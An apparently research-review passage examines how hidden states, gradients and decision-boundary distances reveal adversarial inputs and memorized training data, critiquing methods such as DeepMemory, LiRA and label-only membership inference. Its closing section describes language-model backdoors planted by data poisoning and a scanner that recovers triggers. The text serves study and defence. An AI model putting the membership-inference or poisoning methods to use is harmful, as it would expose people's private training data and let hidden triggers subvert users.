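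Guo and colleagues combined these criteria with a gradient search that pushes successive hidden states in opposite directions, although they normally rise and fall together. They tested it on a language model, a spelling corrector and DeepSpeech. Guiding the search by state coverage gave a success rate 4.17% to 97.22% higher than guiding it by neuron coverage. This is a weak comparison for the language model, because neuron coverage reached its maximum after four inputs and could not guide the search any further.

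### Extension to language models

*LUNA* (2023) applies the state-machine approach to large language models. It reduces the dimensionality of the hidden states with principal component analysis, groups them by grid or by clustering, and builds either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, the states are not directly visible and are inferred from observations that each state produces with certain probabilities. The main application is detecting abnormal behaviour.

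Most language models are transformers, for which the simplification is harder to justify. In a recurrent network, the hidden state contains everything the network retains about the earlier input. A transformer can also use the vectors of all earlier tokens, so the vector for the current token doesn't contain everything that will affect the next one. Two prompts can therefore pass through the same abstract state and continue differently because of a word many tokens earlier. Golshanrad and Faghih left transformers to future work.

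## Finding memorized training data from internal states

The hidden states that Du and colleagues used to spot unusual inputs can also give clues about which training data a model has memorized. A network that can reproduce a sentence from its training data may process it differently from a new sentence. Researchers have looked for such differences in activations, gradients and the paths between abstract states. They often struggle to tell whether the differences they find come from memorization or from the kind of text that models tend to memorize.

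### Verbatim memorization and membership inference

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a stretch of its training data word for word. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, call a 100-token paragraph memorized if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produces the other 50 exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, use 32 tokens for each part and compute a score:

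M = (generated tokens that match the training text) / (tokens in the continuation)

If 24 of the 32 tokens match, the score is 0.75. The text counts as fully memorized only if the score is 1.

The result depends on the length of the prompt. In an earlier study of Pythia models, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024), the number of memorized sequences rose with longer prompts and fell with longer continuations. A match also doesn't prove that the model stored the text, because a model could continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having seen that list.

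Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, define membership inference as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the general population, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1

so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Accuracy can hide a serious breach. Suppose an attacker examines 500 training records and 500 others, names ten as training records and is right about nine. Accuracy is only 50.8%, but nine people have lost their privacy to an attacker with good reason to be confident. Leino and Fredrikson therefore put more weight on precision, which is 90% in this example.

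### Activations and gradients

An attacker who has the weights can compute every activation and gradient. Gradients measure how the model's error on a record would change if each weight changed slightly. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tested which of the two helps with membership inference, which is determining whether a record was in the training data, in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. They trained an attack model on records whose membership they knew, then tested it on equal numbers of other members and non-members. The records came from CIFAR-100 (photographs), Texas100 (hospital records) and Purchase100 (shopping histories).

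| Dataset and network | Network's accuracy, training / test | Attack using final output | Attack using layer activations | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% / 44% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% / 73% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% / 82% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 81.6% / 52% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 100% / 80% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

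Attacks that used activations were barely more accurate than attacks that used only the model's final output. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features that apply equally well to new data, while later layers contain much the same membership information as the output. Using gradients improved accuracy over the output attack by 6.6 percentage points on DenseNet. This gain looks much larger in the paper's introduction, which gives the output attack's accuracy on DenseNet as 54.5%, while the results table gives 67.7%.

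Gradients carry information about membership because training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training records, which pushes those records' gradients towards zero. In a standard classifier's last layer, the gradient for the weight between a neuron with activation a and the correct class is

gradient = (p − 1) × a

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a is 2, a training image with p = 0.99 has a gradient of −0.02, while a new image with p = 0.8 has one of −0.4. This gradient depends only on the output, the true label and an activation, so in the last layer part of the benefit may come from giving the attack model the information in a more convenient form.

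A much simpler attack would have done better on AlexNet than any in the table. Leino and Fredrikson describe a "naive" attack that guesses a record was in the training data whenever the network labels it correctly. AlexNet labels 99% of training images correctly and 56% of test images incorrectly, so this attack would be right about 77.5% of the time. On DenseNet it would be right only 59% of the time. The results for networks that do well on new data are therefore better evidence that gradients reveal more about membership than correct labels do.

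Nasr and colleagues also studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together by exchanging weight updates instead of data. The central server sees many versions of each participant's model. When the participants were training a DenseNet model, the server could infer whether a record was in a participant's training data with 79.2% accuracy. A malicious server can also change the weights to increase the error on a chosen record. If the record is in a participant's training data, that participant's next round of training sharply reduces the error. Accuracy rose to 87.3% when the server also withheld the other participants' updates from the target.

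### Features that matter only in the training data

In their main tests, Nasr and colleagues trained the attack model on known training records. For CIFAR-100, the attacker had half of the 50,000 training images. They also tried versions that didn't need known training records, with somewhat lower accuracy. Leino and Fredrikson object that the main tests assume the attacker has far more knowledge than is usual in such tests. Their own attack uses the model's weights and separate data from the same population, but no training records.

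Leino and Fredrikson's attack looks for features that a network uses only because of coincidences in its training data. They trained a network to recognise faces, and one training photograph of Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. The network relied on his face in three test photographs but on the background in this one. It labelled all four correctly, so an attacker who saw only the labels would have missed the difference.

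A second example shows how to turn such a coincidence into a probability. Suppose every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of their pictures overall, but one wears them in 30% of their training pictures. If an attacker initially considers a picture of this person equally likely to be a training picture or a new one, the probability that a picture with sunglasses came from the training set is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The attacker doesn't know the 30% figure, but can see that the network gives sunglasses an unusually large weight for this person. The attacker can combine many weak clues of this kind to reach a confident conclusion.

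Leino and Fredrikson report that their attack outperformed earlier black-box attacks and that an attacker could make it more precise by acting only on confident predictions. Raising the confidence threshold sometimes lowered the precision of the older approach, which trains substitute "shadow" models and learns from their outputs.

They also tested differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. Smaller values of its parameter ε give stronger protection. Small values weakened the attack but often made the model much less accurate. At ε = 16, which developers sometimes use, the attack could be nearly as accurate as on an unprotected model.

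### DeepMemory's map of memorized states

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMemory*, adapted the state-machine approach to LSTM language models. They built a Markov chain from the hidden states, as Du and colleagues had done, but replaced the regular grid with clusters and recorded where memorized text goes. Once the hidden states for the training sentences are available, the new parts of the method are:

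1. Reduce each hidden state to fewer numbers, choosing how many so that the loss of information stays close to a set level.
2. Group the reduced states with DBSCAN, a method that forms clusters where many points lie close together. Each cluster is one abstract state.
3. Find the memorized sequences. A string of training text counts as memorized if it is the network's most likely continuation of the words before it.
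4. For each abstract state s, calculate its memorization probability, Pr(s), which is the share of visits that come from memorized sequences.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the network continues "Ian goes" with "home at 6 pm on weekdays", exactly as in a training sentence. If 100 of the 300 visits to the abstract state for "home" come from memorized sequences, that state's memorization probability is 1/3.

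To assess a new sequence, the method matches each hidden state to the nearest one from training and multiplies the probabilities along the path:

score = Πᵢ Tr(sᵢ₋₁ → sᵢ) × Pr(sᵢ)

Tr is the Markov chain's transition probability, which is set to 1 for the first state because it has no predecessor. Suppose a sequence visits three states with memorization probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and the two moves between them have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The score is the product of these five numbers, or about 0.11. A sequence with a high score probably occurs in the training data.

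Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a network with 3,000 hidden units, trained separately on WikiText-103 (text from Wikipedia) and the English parts of two translation datasets, WMT2017 and IWSLT2016. With one setting, clustering reduced millions of hidden states from WikiText-103 to 40,121 abstract states. Depending on the dataset and settings, memorized sequences visited 6.8% to 24.5% of the abstract states and made at most about 4% of the transitions.

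### How well it recognised training text

In the main test, the method had to predict which sequences from test sentences also occurred in the training data. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and compared the results with random scores.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Precision, random | Recall, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
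| WMT2017 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| IWSLT2016 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

DeepMemory's average recall of 0.92 is not impressive by itself, because a method that flags every sequence has a recall of 1. Random scores should give a precision roughly equal to the share of sequences that are in the training data, which is about 30% for WMT2017. Flagging every WMT2017 sequence would therefore give a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.30, almost exactly DeepMemory's result. On IWSLT2016, DeepMemory's precision of 0.62 did improve on the 0.50 expected from random scores.

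The definition of a correct answer also makes the test hard to interpret. The test sentences weren't in the training set, so a match meant only that the extracted words also occurred somewhere in the training text. Common phrases such as "at the end of the day" occur in almost any large collection of text, and a network can predict their last words from general patterns of English. A method that recognised common phrases could do well on this test without finding anything private.

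Perplexity would have been a useful baseline. It measures how poorly a model predicts a sentence:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 give a perplexity of √16, or 4. Zhu and colleagues found that sentences with longer memorized sequences had lower perplexity, so perplexity alone might identify many of them, and it needs no hidden states. They compared DeepMemory only with random scores, which leaves open whether its map of states adds anything.

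In a smaller experiment that came closer to a privacy breach, the researchers trained a network to memorize the sentence "the credit number is 281265017" and then scored sentences that differed only in the number. The memorized sentence scored highest. Common phrases can't explain this result because the wording was otherwise identical, but the experiment tested only one planted secret.

### A threshold that doesn't fit the formula

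The published formula is hard to reconcile with the threshold of 0.5 and the reported recall of 0.75. On WikiText-103, the states visited by memorized sequences had an average memorization probability of 0.63. Multiplying that average across six states gives 0.63⁶, or about 0.06, and the transition probabilities can only reduce this. The highest probability of any state was 0.79, and three states at that level give 0.49, so no sequence of three or more words could reach the threshold.

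Zhu and colleagues may have rescaled the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe, such as by taking the sixth root of a six-word sequence's score to undo the effect of length. But rescaling wouldn't explain the results on IWSLT2016, where the states had an average probability of only 0.19 and recall was 1.00. The reported effect of length is also unexpected. Under the formula, adding a word to a sequence can never raise its score, but longer sequences scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.14.

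The AUROC of 0.73 is easier to trust than the precision and recall, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

### Retraining on altered text

Zhu and colleagues also tried to remove memorized sequences from the network. They altered the memorized sequences that scored above 0.5, trained the network again on the changed data, and counted how many of the original memorized sequences were still memorized. The four methods of alteration were replacing rare words with synonyms, reordering words, deleting the sequence, and combining replacement with reordering. For comparison, they altered a random half of all memorized sequences in the same ways. The table gives averages over the four methods.

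| Dataset | Altered by score | Remaining | Altered at random | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 4.10% | 2.83% | 50% | 5.91% |
| WMT2017 | 0.89% | 2.65% | 50% | 1.99% |
| IWSLT2016 | 2.80% | 9.47% | 50% | 13.12% |

Choosing sequences by score left fewer of them than random choice did on two datasets, but random choice did slightly better on WMT2017. The random method changed far more text, so Zhu and colleagues see the results as support for targeted changes.

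On WMT2017, DeepMemory altered fewer than 1% of the memorized sequences, but more than 97% disappeared after retraining, so at least 96% must have disappeared without being altered. Retraining by itself may explain this, since it may change which continuations a network ranks first, especially for short phrases with several plausible endings. Retraining on the original data would show how many sequences disappear anyway, and altering a random 0.89% would show whether the choice of sequences matters. Without these two controls, the experiment provides little evidence that DeepMemory helped remove the memorized sequences.

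The threshold is puzzling here too. On WMT2017, a threshold of 0.5 caught every training sequence in the earlier test but excluded more than 99% of the memorized sequences in the training data.

Zhu and colleagues state that the changes didn't reduce the model's performance, but they report no perplexity or other measure of quality after retraining. They argue that the effect would be trivial because only a small share of the text was altered. That may be true, but they could have measured the effect by running the retrained models on the test data.

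A separate experiment compared networks trained with and without regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. On WikiText-103, an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, reduced the share of transitions made by memorized sequences from 8.59% to 1.89%. The share of states these sequences visited fell less, from 27.9% to 21.7%.

### Signs of recall in transformers

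Researchers have followed how a transformer's prediction develops from layer to layer. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) needed text that a model could complete only from memory, so they chose idioms such as "play it by ear", whose last word has little to do with the literal meaning of the others. They removed idioms that a model might guess: those with fewer than four words, those whose ending several models could predict from part of the phrase, and those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. This left 814 idioms. GPT-2 medium, one of the four models tested, completed 364 of them correctly, and Haviv and colleagues treated these as memorized.

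To see what a model would predict at an intermediate layer, they applied the calculation that normally follows only the last layer:

p = softmax(E h)

Here h is the hidden state, E is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For memorized idioms, the prediction developed in two phases. In the lower layers, the final answer moved from thousands of places below the top of the ranking to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6. For other text, the phases were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

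Haviv and colleagues tested which layers retrieve memorized answers by setting neurons to zero. This damaged recall in the early layers but had no effect in the upper layers, which suggests that the early layers retrieve the stored answer. A linear classifier that used the predicted token's rank and probability at each layer separated memorized from non-memorized predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy.

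That classifier may partly detect the model's confidence rather than memorization. The memorized idioms were defined as those the model completed correctly, and an idiom has only one right ending. Ordinary sentences usually have many plausible endings, so the model spreads its probability more widely. A fairer test would include text that the model can complete just as confidently from general knowledge of language, such as an alphabetical list.

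Chen, Han and Miyao later read predictions from intermediate layers in a similar way and found a sharp late rise in probability for both memorized and unmemorized text. The rise therefore seems to be a normal part of producing an answer, which is another reason for caution. Memorized tokens did have higher probabilities in the later layers, often above 0.5.

### Locating memorized paragraphs

Stoehr and colleagues looked for the parts of a model involved in reproducing whole paragraphs of its training data. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small, open 12-layer model whose training data is public. Of 13,450 training paragraphs, the model reproduced 442 exactly. The researchers compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

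Memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall than non-memorized ones, as Nasr and colleagues' reasoning would predict, and a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which determine how much information to take from each earlier token. One notable head, in layer 1, concentrated on the rarest words in a paragraph. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

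In support of this idea, replacing the word "email" with a random token in a memorized newsletter invitation made the model produce 45 fewer correct tokens. The replaced word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. On average, though, memorized paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others.

They also tested whether the weights they had found matter for recall. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for an objective that combined making memorized paragraphs less likely with keeping the model's output on other paragraphs the same. Ten update steps on these weights removed more memorized text, and disturbed other text less, than updating all the weights. Updating a random 0.1% didn't work. These results are stronger evidence that the selected weights matter for recall than the gradient pattern alone, although the targeted updates still changed the model's output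 on some other paragraphs.

The memorized and non-memorized paragraphs may differ in more than memorization. The memorized ones include newsletter invitations, a baseball trademark notice and code for web page menus. Such standard text can appear in the training data thousands of times, and the most frequent paragraph in the collection appeared 40,382 times. A classifier trained on activations from the two groups might therefore learn to recognise boilerplate rather than memorization. Such a classifier could detect recitation while a model is writing, but Stoehr and colleagues leave it to future work.

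### Differences between model families

To find out which results hold more widely, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models from six families with public training data: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. Within a family, larger models memorized more. The memorization rate differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%.

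They then added random noise to the hidden states in the first layer and compared the behaviour of the attention heads with and without it. The later layers removed part of the noise, but less successfully for memorized text. Stoehr and colleagues seemingly found the opposite, that memorized paragraphs were harder to disrupt, but their experiment differed in two ways. They replaced one token completely instead of changing every token a little, and they counted correct tokens instead of comparing internal similarity.

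Next, Chen and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measured how much of the recited text changed. (The paper's formula counts unchanged tokens, but its explanation requires counting changed ones.) For each model, they compared the most important 20% of heads across texts. The overlap between two texts' sets of heads is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Sets chosen at random would overlap by about 11%.

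In the OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights, the overlap in important heads averaged 97% between texts of the same kind but only 22% between different kinds, such as code and ordinary prose. About 1.4% of its heads were important for every kind. The largest Pythia and StarCoder models had no such heads. Important heads were distributed across the layers similarly within a model family but differently between families, so a detector that monitors particular heads would probably need to be recalibrated for each family.

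The test removed heads only while models were reciting memorized text, so some of the important heads may be needed to write any text of that kind. Repeating the test on unmemorized code and prose would distinguish heads used for recitation from those used for writing in general. The kind of text matters because memorization is uneven. In the largest Pythia model, 74% of memorized sequences were highly structured text such as code, and 9% were free prose. The 2024 study also found that sequences with similar memorization scores had last-layer hidden states that lay close together, which might partly reflect differences in content.

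### Membership tests on language models

Several recent methods use internal signals for membership inference. *AttenMIA* (2026) looks for membership information in the attention mechanism, and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) uses the drift that gradients cause in internal features. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) also lists LUMIA, which applies linear probes to a model's internal states.

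The evidence for such a method depends on the data used to test it. Suppose a researcher uses news articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. The later articles will mention people and events that the earlier ones don't. A probe can then separate the groups by detecting a new name in the hidden states, even if the model had never trained on any of the articles. Differences in topic or source can cause the same problem, much as dangerous topics did for Schwarz's probes.

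A simple check on membership tests is to run a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each text without using the model. Any success it has must come from differences between the member and non-member texts. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) includes this check among its comparisons. In one set of results, the classifier found 9.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 10%, about what guessing would achieve, while six established membership tests found between 15.3% and 17.5%. Since word counts did not distinguish the groups, the tests were probably picking up some real information about membership, but they missed more than four-fifths of the members.

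Even when the training texts and unseen texts are well matched, individual texts vary in difficulty. A model may give a higher probability to a simple sentence it never saw than to a rare sentence it trained on. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much further the model could reduce its error on a text. After training, the model should have little room to improve on texts it trained on and more on texts it didn't. The method estimates this room by probing the model with similar public texts or altered versions of the text itself.

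The most direct way to allow for difficulty is to compare models trained with and without the same text. Suppose models that trained on a sentence give it an average log-probability of −2, and models that didn't give it −3. A score of −2.1 from the model being tested then suggests that it trained on the sentence, however easy or rare the sentence is. LiRA, one of the strongest membership attacks, relies on such reference models. Training them takes a lot of compute, so researchers have mostly used the approach on small models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extended it to versions of GPT-2 with up to 1 billion weights, using more than 20 billion tokens of training text. Researchers could test activation-based methods the same way, by checking whether a probe's score for a text changes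 when they add that text to the training data.

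## How adversarial detection and memorization analysis compare

Zhu and colleagues presented DeepMemory in 2021 as a way to study memorization, which they said was missing from most research on the internal behaviour of neural networks. That research had been used to detect adversarial examples and guide security testing, but it "rarely targets a model's internal memorization behavior". This was a fair description of the software-testing research they cited. Two of their three examples, DeepStellar and Zhang and colleagues' study of uncertainty, don't look for training data.

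Privacy researchers had already used internal signals for this purpose. Nasr and colleagues trained membership attacks on activations and gradients in 2018, and Leino and Fredrikson used a network's weights and internal features in 2019. The word "rarely" allows for such exceptions, but Zhu and colleagues also call DeepMemory the first work to analyse, detect and help repair memorization in recurrent networks. That claim is too strong. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019), from which they borrowed their credit-number experiment, had already tested language models for unintended memorization.

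The earlier white-box attacks targeted classifiers, while DeepMemory mapped a language model's hidden states and recorded the states that memorized text passes through. Zhu and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to help developers find memorized text during quality assurance, before anyone attacks the model.

### Two alarms on one Markov chain

A distance-based detector flags inputs whose activations are unlike those of the training data, while memorization analysis flags inputs that show signs of having been in the training data. Neither should flag most inputs, since an ordinary new sentence resembles the training text without being part of it.

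Suppose a tester builds a Markov chain from a language model's training traces. One alarm sounds if an input makes a transition that never occurred in training. The other sounds if DeepMemory's score, the product of the transition and memorization probabilities along the path, exceeds 0.2. Three inputs of three words each give these results:

| Path | Transition probabilities | Memorization probabilities | Score | Alarm |
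|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → D → B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | Unseen transition |
| A → B → C | 1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.27 | Memorization |
| E → F → G | 1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.001 | None |

The score for A → B → C is (1 × 0.6) × (0.8 × 0.7) × (0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.27. The path E → F → G uses equally common transitions, but few visits to its states come from memorized sequences, so a normal path alone does not suggest memorization. The rule about unseen transitions simplifies the method of Du and colleagues, who compare an input's trace with those of reference inputs.

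In this example, the two alarms can never sound together because one unseen transition reduces the score to zero, which could hide a real leak. Suppose a model has memorized a 40-word medical note and the tester checks a copy with one word changed. If the change causes an unseen transition, the score is zero even though the other 39 words may follow the memorized path.

### Differences in the task

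| | Adversarial detection | Memorization analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What is sought | An input altered to cause a wrong output | Training data that someone could reproduce or recognise from the model |
| Ground truth | The tester makes the attacks and knows which inputs they are | The training set, which outsiders often can't see |
| Who controls the input | The attacker | The developer in an audit; the attacker in membership inference |
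| Access needed | Usually activations for every input, while the network is in use | Activations and training data for an audit; sometimes only output labels for an attack |
| Remedy | Reject the input or pass it to a person | Change the training data or the training method, then retrain |
| Main threat to validity | An attacker who adapts to the detector | Members and non-members that differ in topic, date or difficulty |

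An operator can reject an adversarial input as soon as it arrives. Memorized data stays in the weights, so even if the operator blocks one request for it, a later request could still extract it. The operator also wants a detector to separate adversarial inputs from normal ones as well as possible, but wants a membership attack to fail to separate training examples from other data, because success shows that the model leaks information about its training data.

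Adaptive attacks matter less in an ordinary memorization audit, because the developer chooses the texts and nobody is trying to hide them. They matter more if an attacker has planted data in the training set.

### Why 97% and 0.73 can't be ranked

DeepStellar's AUROC of 97% and DeepMemory's of 0.73 do not show that hidden states reveal attacks better than they reveal memorization. The 97% is the best result across many settings, for one attack on handwritten digits, while the 0.73 is an average over three text collections.

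The highest possible AUROC may also differ between the two tasks. Suppose half of the training sequences leave a perfect trace in a model and the other half leave none. The best possible test would rank the first half above every non-member and do no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A score of 0.73 would then be close to the maximum, but it would be weak if every training sequence left a clear trace. DeepMemory's experiments don't establish which case is closer to reality.

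A more useful comparison would apply both kinds of analysis to the same model and compare each with a simple baseline, such as output confidence for attacks and perplexity for memorization. The improvement over each baseline would show how much the hidden states contribute.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial detection and memorization analysis can both use an input's distance from the decision boundary. Many adversarial examples lie just across the boundary, which is why mutation testing can detect them. Training records tend to lie further from it than new records do. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used this difference to infer whether a record was in the training set from a classifier's labels alone.

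Their reasoning starts with a linear classifier that has two classes. Its confidence and an input's distance from the boundary are

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

If the weights are (3, 4), ‖w‖ is 5. An input for which w·x + b is 5 is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and gets a confidence of 0.993. If w·x + b is 2.5, the distance is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.924. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore learns as much as one who sees the confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship in deep networks and tested it.

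They measured the distance with HopSkipJump, an adversarial attack that needs only labels. It starts from an image that the network labels differently from the record and moves along the boundary towards the record. The estimated distance is the size of the smallest change found that alters the record's label. They predicted that a record was in the training data if its distance exceeded a threshold tuned on a substitute network. They assigned a distance of 0 to any record that the network already mislabelled.

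On CIFAR-100, the boundary attack correctly identified whether an image was in the training set 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used confidence scores. Guessing that every image the model labelled correctly was a training image gave 83.5%, so measuring the distance to the decision boundary added 4.5 percentage points. The full boundary attack used about 2,500 queries per image, which cost roughly $0.25. With fewer than 300 queries, adding random noise to the image and counting how often the label stayed the same worked better.

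Privacy defences that disguise only the confidence scores do not stop the noise attack. MemGuard, for example, changes the scores but keeps the labels. On a set of Texas hospital records, it reduced the accuracy of the confidence attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is chance, but the noise attack stayed at 80.3%. MemGuard's original tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence, the same mistake that made many adversarial detectors look robust. Differential privacy and a strong L2 penalty did reduce the leak, but they also made the network much less accurate. With differential privacy, the loss of accuracy was much smaller when training started from a network trained on other data.

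The networks in these experiments had small training sets and fitted them much better than new data, which makes membership easier to infer. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) independently found that training records typically lie further from the boundary. However, this distance is hard to measure reliably. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual form of HopSkipJump depends heavily on its random starting image and missed the best boundary point for more than half of the samples. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks typically need many queries and have difficulty finding many members at a low false-positive rate.

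Distance to the decision boundary doesn't reliably separate adversarial, new and memorized inputs. BIM can push an image so deep into the wrong class that someone who didn't know the correct label could mistake it for a training record.

Some training records are also outliers, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues defined as records with few neighbours in the last hidden layer of a substitute network. Concentrating their membership attack on these records made it more precise, except against networks trained with differential privacy or a strong L2 penalty. A record can therefore lie far from most training data and still be easy to recognise as part of it. A Mahalanobis detector might flag such a record because it is far from the class mean, whereas a detector that stores every training vector would measure a distance of zero because the record itself is stored.

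### Adversarial training can expose training data

Training a network on adversarial examples moves the boundary away from the training images but may have much less effect around new images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this makes membership easier to infer. They guessed that an image was in the training data if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. They measured that confidence on either the unaltered image or an adversarial version of it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with the 8/255 limit, for an ordinary network and for networks from three kinds of adversarial training.

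| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images, training / test | Accuracy under attack, training / test | Membership accuracy, unaltered image | Membership accuracy, adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% / 87.3% | 96.1% / 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 100% / 90.1% | 40.6% / 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
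| Difference-based | 99.5% / 88.0% | 76.1% / 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

Projected gradient descent raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.9% to 51.3%. Most of this advantage follows from the network's accuracy under attack, which was 96.1% on training images but only 46.6% on test images. An attacker who guessed "training image" whenever the network withstood an attack would be right about 74.7% of the time (50% + (96.1% − 46.6%) / 2). The confidence threshold adds only one percentage point to this accuracy.

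Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest membership accuracy, so a real attacker would probably do slightly worse. But they found greater leakage with all six defences they tested, including three that aim for provable robustness. On photographs of faces, a network trained with one of these methods gave the attacker 4.5 times the advantage that an ordinary network did.

Adding a detector to the ordinary network avoids this increase because the network's weights don't change. But the detector could itself leak information about the training data if it stores training activations and the operator shows its scores to users. A score that reveals a distance of zero to the nearest stored vector would strongly suggest that the input is a training record.

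### Detecting attacks through influential training examples

The influence of training data can also help expose an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) identified the training images that most affected the network's decision on an input, then checked whether those images were close to the input in activation space. They tend to be close for a normal image but often aren't for an adversarial one.

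The influence of a training image z on the network's error for an input x is approximately

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(x) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for x and z, and H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change. Suppose a network has one weight, the gradients are 2 and 3, and H is 4. The influence is −(2 × 3) / 4 = −1.5, so giving z more importance in training would reduce the error on x, which makes z a helpful image. If one gradient had the opposite sign, the influence would be +1.5 and z would be harmful.

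The detector finds the training images that most helped and most harmed the network's prediction for an input. It records each image's distance from the input in activation space and its rank among the input's nearest neighbours. A logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial images then uses these numbers to classify the input.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.995 against C&W and 0.993 against DeepFool, compared with 0.965 and 0.975 for the Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.965 against C&W but only 0.772 against DeepFool. Distance to the helpful images contributed most to detection. In a test with DeepFool on CIFAR-10, it alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, the same as all the measurements together.

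The method is too slow for most services because it must estimate how the training images influence every new input. Cohen and colleagues used a random sample of 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they ran the detector on test data.

They also attacked their own detector and concluded that it was robust, because its accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. But the attack was a poor test. It kept the altered image close to the training images most helpful for the original image, whereas the detector, according to their description of the method, looks up those most helpful for the altered image's prediction. An attacker would do better to move the altered image towards the images the detector looks up.

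### Backdoors and memorized triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, and it stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase or a pattern of meaning (*On the Privacy of LLMs*, 2026). In data poisoning, the attacker plants the behaviour by adding examples with the trigger to the training data. A string can then be both memorized training data and part of an attack.

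Bullwinkel and colleagues' Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner (2026) uses this overlap. It tries to make a suspect model output memorized poisoning examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a 10% false positive rate would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none. In a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models.

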